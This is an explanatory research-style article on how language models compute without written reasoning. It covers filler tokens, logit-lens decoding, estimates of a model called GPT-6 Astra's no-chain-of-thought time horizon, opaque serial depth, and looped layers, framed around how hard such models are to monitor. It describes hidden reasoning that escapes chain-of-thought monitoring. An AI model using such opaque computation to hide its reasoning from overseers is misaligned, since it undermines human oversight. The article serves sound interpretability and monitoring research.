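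Accuracy fell on the scheming task, most sharply with only ten filler tokens. The task has just 106 questions, but the drop is too large to attribute to chance. As with the Qwen models, filler tokens can evidently lower accuracy as well as raise it.

### Reading results from the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked for intermediate results at the filler positions of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used four kinds of question whose intermediate results are easy to name:

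- one fact plus a number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93
- the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon
- a letter of a name that the model has to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana
- a value in a system of equations, where all the numbers are in the prompt

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with fillers | Kimi K2, without → with fillers |
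|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | – |
| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 was tested on easier equations, so the two models' results in the last row aren't comparable. On the first task, dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well, but the gain from scrambled sequences was about 10 points smaller.

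The researchers used the logit lens to read the activations. A model normally converts only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the activations at earlier layers, which shows what word or number they most resemble.

When the task was to add two facts, the first fact was most readable at the first few dots and the second at later dots. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both facts were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

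The equations show more clearly what the dots contribute. In one problem, `bec` is 50, `cad` is twice `bec` minus 21, and the question is what twice `cad` minus 29 equals. The model has to find 100, then 79, then 158, then 129. Without fillers, these values appear at the answer's position, with earlier values in lower layers and later values in higher ones. With 25 dots, the values appear in the same layer order but are spread across the dots. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value appears just before the model writes it.

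The theory leads us to expect this. The chain of four values is apparently short enough for the model's layers. The dots may help by giving the model more positions at which to find the right variables among the irrelevant ones, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

### Moving results between questions

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on these intermediate results by replacing the keys and values at the filler positions with those from another question. Later positions get information from the fillers only through these keys and values, so the swap replaces everything the fillers could pass on to the answer.

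The experiment on the first task used 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the donor question's answer rose on average from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. For the equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place, but the model gave it in only 6% of cases. So the fillers influence the answer, but the model also gets information from elsewhere, presumably directly from the question.

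With two facts and 50 dots, the researchers could move one fact at a time. Transplanting all 53 filler tokens raised the donor's answer by 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where the logit lens revealed the first fact raised it by 65 places, while transplanting the other 41 raised it by 12. This is good evidence that the model stores the fact at the positions identified with the lens.

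These tests partly resolve the doubt raised by Qwen3's blocked fillers, because they show that fillers in DeepSeek V3 pass on information specific to the question. The two results come from different models and tasks, and fillers may help for several reasons at once.

### Decoding without the right answers

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which values to look for, but they also built a method that uses only the activations. For each question, it applies the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers and subtracts the average result over all questions, which removes tokens that always appear. It then adds up the scores and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Another language model is given this list, without the question or the answer, and guesses what the first model was working on.

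Among questions that the models answered correctly, the right intermediate results were in the top two tokens for 35% to 85%, depending on the task and model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the guesser, the figure rose to between 82% and 94%.

The guesser relies heavily on context. Its accuracy on DeepSeek V3's sums of two facts fell from 82% to 36% when the researchers removed all tokens except numbers. The full list often contains the names of the elements, which help identify their atomic numbers. For the equations, which have no such context, the guesser added nothing.

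Brauer and colleagues chose their tasks because each result can be expressed as a single number or name, and the logit lens works on these tasks. It can't detect computations that don't resemble any word in the vocabulary or that take place in the attention patterns. It also requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can't use it to find out what Astra does with 500 filler tokens in a competition problem.

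## Solving maths and puzzles with no written reasoning

With shuffled cups or chains of pointers, we know which intermediate results an answer needs and can compare how many there are with the number of layers. Nobody can list the steps that a typical competition mathematics problem needs, so researchers measure its difficulty by how long people take to solve it. GPT-6 Astra, answering immediately and without filler tokens, solved 77% of 897 such problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model.

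### Difficulty in human minutes

A model's no-CoT time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time when it has to answer at once. Gould, Ward and colleagues estimated it in *Think Fast* (June 2026), using data from 2019 to April 2026. They fitted a logistic curve to each model's results on questions with different human solving times. We can write the curve as

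*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ˢ)

where *p* is the probability of a right answer to a question that takes people time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *s* determines how steeply accuracy falls as questions get longer. If *h* is 20 minutes and *s* is 0.55, the model gets 80% of questions right at about 1.6 minutes, 50% at 20 minutes and 20% at about 4 hours.

The method first rescales results so that guessing scores zero. It also gives every benchmark, or set of test questions, the same weight, so one with 5,000 questions counts no more than one with 50. To find the margin of error, the researchers repeat the fit 10,000 times on random resamples of the data and allow for errors in the human times.

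GPT-5.5's horizon was 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The interval is presumably so wide because the benchmarks differ greatly, so the result depends on which ones the sample includes. Gould and colleagues' median forecast was that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, which is roughly one doubling a year.

### A test suite that Astra almost solves

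In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* repeated the measurement for Astra with 31 benchmarks that require only a short answer. Another six require longer answers, such as computer programs. These don't test a single forward pass, because a model makes another pass for every token it writes.

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. This makes its horizon hard to estimate, because the horizon is where the fitted curve crosses 50%, and the suite has too few long tasks that Astra fails. Many of its failures are on short puzzles, so the curve is nearly flat (*s* = 0.28), and a small change in it moves the 50% point by hours. The direct fit gives a horizon of 2.5 hours. The median of the resampled fits is 7.2 hours, with a lower limit of 13 minutes and no meaningful upper limit.

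The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the direct estimate to 19 minutes, with an interval from about 8 minutes to 1 hour. The next table shows how the median estimate changes with the number of imaginary benchmarks and the length of the shortest one.

| Shortest imaginary tasks | 1 benchmark | 3 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks | 20 benchmarks |
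|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 hours | 37 min | 18 min | 13 min |
| 4 hours | 1.2 hours | 43 min | 24 min | 19 min |
| 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 60 min | 36 min | 28 min |

It is reasonable to assume that Astra can't do four days of human work in one pass, but there is no principled way to choose how many four-day benchmarks to add. The researchers added ten to balance the ten that Astra had nearly solved. Removing the nearly solved benchmarks instead gives an estimate of 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it leaves out the tasks Astra does best. The researchers guess 15 to 40 minutes.

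The task length at which Astra gets 80% of questions right, measured by how long people take, depends much less on these choices, because the suite has plenty of real tasks of about that length. The direct fits put it at 1 minute without the imaginary tasks and 1.5 minutes with them. So Astra can answer some questions that take people half an hour, but it is reliable only on much shorter ones.

Even 8 minutes, the low end of the rough range for Astra, is above the level that the forecast expected by 2028.

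### Large gains on some tasks and small ones on others

The table compares the two models' accuracy on individual tasks. The last column gives Astra's horizon on each task alone, if its results vary enough to estimate one. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids. KenKen is a puzzle similar to sudoku in which groups of cells must also produce given totals or products.

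| Task | GPT-5.5 | Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% | – |
| Predicting the test results of code | 54% | 98% | – |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 min |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1% | 55% | 5.7 min |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 min |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 min |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 s |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% | 15 s |

Astra's horizon is about 100 times as long for competition mathematics as for KenKen, so a single figure describes it poorly across tasks. Human time is also a poor measure of how many steps must happen in order. A person may spend 20 minutes looking for the idea that solves a mathematics problem, while a model may recognise it at once from similar problems. In sudoku and KenKen, each number placed restricts the others, and the solver may have to try a number, follow its consequences and go back. Perhaps no familiar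 idea can replace this search.

The chains of lookups had up to ten hops, and Astra made no errors at any length. If the prompt contains all the links, the pointer-doubling construction of Sanford and colleagues can follow ten hops with five layers. GPT-5.5's lower score is therefore more likely to reflect what it had learned than a shortage of layers.

*Astra is hard to monitor* (September 2026) reports a second estimate for mathematics, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which put Astra's horizon at about 30 minutes. The institute had little time for testing and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

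### Counting the steps in one pass

A time horizon measures what a model achieves, but not how many steps its architecture allows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure that limit with opaque serial depth, the longest chain of basic operations between two points at which people can read what the model has produced. An ordinary transformer's tokens are readable, so its opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass, even if it writes thousands of tokens. If the model fed its final vector back into the first layer 100 times without writing anything readable, the depth would be about 100 times as large.

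A basic operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. As an example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. The hidden units then set negative results to zero.

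| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Set negatives to zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The first layer has only one input, so it has nothing to add. The two later layers each add four numbers in pairs, which takes two rounds, bringing the total depth to 9. With eight units per hidden layer instead of four, each of these sums would take one more round, raising the depth to 11. Making a network wider therefore adds far less depth than adding layers does.

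Strictly, the depth of a network is the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in one particular circuit, which gives an upper bound on the depth. The table shows their results for Google's Gemma 3 models, where *T* is the number of tokens.

| Model | Upper bound | At the longest text the model accepts |
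|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that computes such bounds from a model's code in seconds. Its results are about 28% higher than the hand calculations, partly because it separately counts some additions that a person would merge into a larger sum.

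They then applied the program to a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative feed-forward blocks and uses only a few for each token. This model had 91 billion parameters, of which 11 billion were active for any one token. The program gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. A much larger model can therefore have fewer sequential steps.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a similar definition and gives a rough formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers and vectors of *D* entries:

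depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *D*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *T*⌉ + 17)

For 32 layers, 4,096 entries and 131,072 tokens, this gives 32 × 82, or 2,624. Doubling the width raises the figure to 2,752, while running all the layers twice raises it to 5,248. Redwood Research reports that no open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000.

These figures depend on what counts as one operation. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (September 2026) quotes another count, by which a forward pass of GPT-3 takes only about 400 serial operations. A high count also doesn't guarantee more reasoning. Redwood Research attributes the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in its own definition, which counts long chains of operations that do very little computation.

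### Models that repeat their layers

Theorists have shown what a transformer could gain from running its layers more than once, and some developers now release language models that do so. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model architecture, describes how Nanbeige4.2-3B sends each token's vector through its 22 layers twice. This gives it the depth of a 44-layer model while storing the weights of only 22. Another model, Huginn, repeats only its middle four layers. The two layers before them and the two after run once.

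| Model | Layers stored | Passes | Layers applied per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Huginn | 8 | 32 through the middle four | 132 |

Looping saves memory for weights but not computation, since applying 22 layers twice takes about as much work as applying 44 different layers once. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved results only slightly, not enough to justify the extra computation. Loopie, the largest published looped model in July 2026 with 20 billion parameters, also uses two passes.

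How much looping helps depends on the task. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, so its users can choose how many to run. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, hardly improved after about eight passes, but further passes helped with school mathematics and programming. Raschka also describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed the number of facts a model could store.

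In the grid from the first section, a second pass works like an extra set of higher layers. The model stores separate attention keys and values for each pass, so a later token can read an earlier token's second-pass results only in its own second pass or a later one. If the passes shared keys and values, a later token's first pass could read results from an earlier token's second pass. A chain of hidden steps could then continue from token to token and grow with the length of the text. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing them, which halved the memory needed but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate keys and values.

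### What OpenAI has said about Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses looping. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* that only part of the network is looped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computation graph of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, has a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

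According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers also said that the company had limited looping so that people could still follow the model's reasoning. Raschka thinks looping is very likely but notes that it hasn't been officially confirmed, and that Pachocki's statement would also be true of an ordinary model with twice as many layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra makes three or four passes, assuming that one pass is somewhat shallower than GPT-4, whose design OpenAI has never published.

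Pachocki promised more details. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention the number of layers or passes, and none of the updates listed up to 29 September is about the architecture. It is also unclear whether Pachocki meant the depth for one token or for a whole text, which would matter if Astra's passes share their memory.

### Explaining the jump

Doubling a model's depth could in principle have a large effect. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that, among the open models in *Think Fast*, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, doubling the number of layers would multiply the horizon by about six, raising GPT-5.5's from 3 minutes to 19, the same as the rough estimate for Astra.

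This match is probably a coincidence. The researchers aren't confident in the figure of 1.3, because the open models also differed in other ways. Repeated layers probably add less than new ones, since they reuse the same weights. Pachocki didn't say how deep GPT-5.5 is, so Astra might be twice as deep or no deeper.

The theory also suggests that a factor of two could matter, because a network that combines steps in pairs can handle chains whose length grows exponentially with its depth.

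An informal test in September measured this kind of ability more directly. One researcher generated random programs that repeatedly changed four variables, for example by setting b to b − d, and asked for the final value of one of them. Astra could handle programs about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could. It may have partly guessed, because multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others. To make guessing less useful, the researcher made new versions that used only swaps, or only addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. Astra still handled programs about three times as long. If large models combine swaps in pairs, a chain three times as long needs fewer than two extra rounds of combining.

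Better training could produce the same results without extra depth. Transformers often fail to learn functions that their layers could compute, so an older model may have had unused capacity. Raschka thinks Astra's general improvement comes mainly from better training methods and data. Astra's written reasoning also reveals less about its behaviour than that of earlier models. The OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, similarly attributes this change to a jump in intelligence and not to the architecture.

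*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that general progress can't fully explain the measured 30-minute horizon in mathematics, because it estimates that the earlier trend would have led to only 5 to 9 minutes. But this estimate assumes that answering without written reasoning would improve in step with general progress, and a change in training could also break that link. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth playing a significant part.

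Looping should help more with multi-step problems than with recall, and training that rewards correct reasoning could have the same effect. Astra's gains fit both explanations on several tasks, with 37 points on lookups and 44 on predicting test results, but only 8 or 9 on two sets of A-level exam questions. Neither easily explains the gain of only six points on Sudoku, which needs many dependent steps.

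Memorisation could account for part of the gain in mathematics, since competition problems and their solutions circulate online, but it can't explain Astra's lead on the randomly generated programs. Astra's accuracy in mathematics also rose by 12 points with filler tokens, which would be surprising if the model were only recalling answers.

Differences in how the models were tested may also have affected their scores. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a new prompt that told Astra to answer from immediate recall, with its reasoning setting on low. GPT-5.5 answered the standard prompt with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's interface showed no reasoning tokens for Astra. The researchers doubt that the new prompt affects their conclusions, but they don't report GPT-5.5's scores with it. A better prompt might explain a gain of a few points, but hardly the rise from 1% to 55% on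 ARC-AGI-2.

The evidence that Astra can compute more before it writes anything is much stronger than the evidence for any particular cause of that improvement. If Astra does loop, running it with fewer passes on the same questions would show how much the extra depth contributes, but only OpenAI can run that test.
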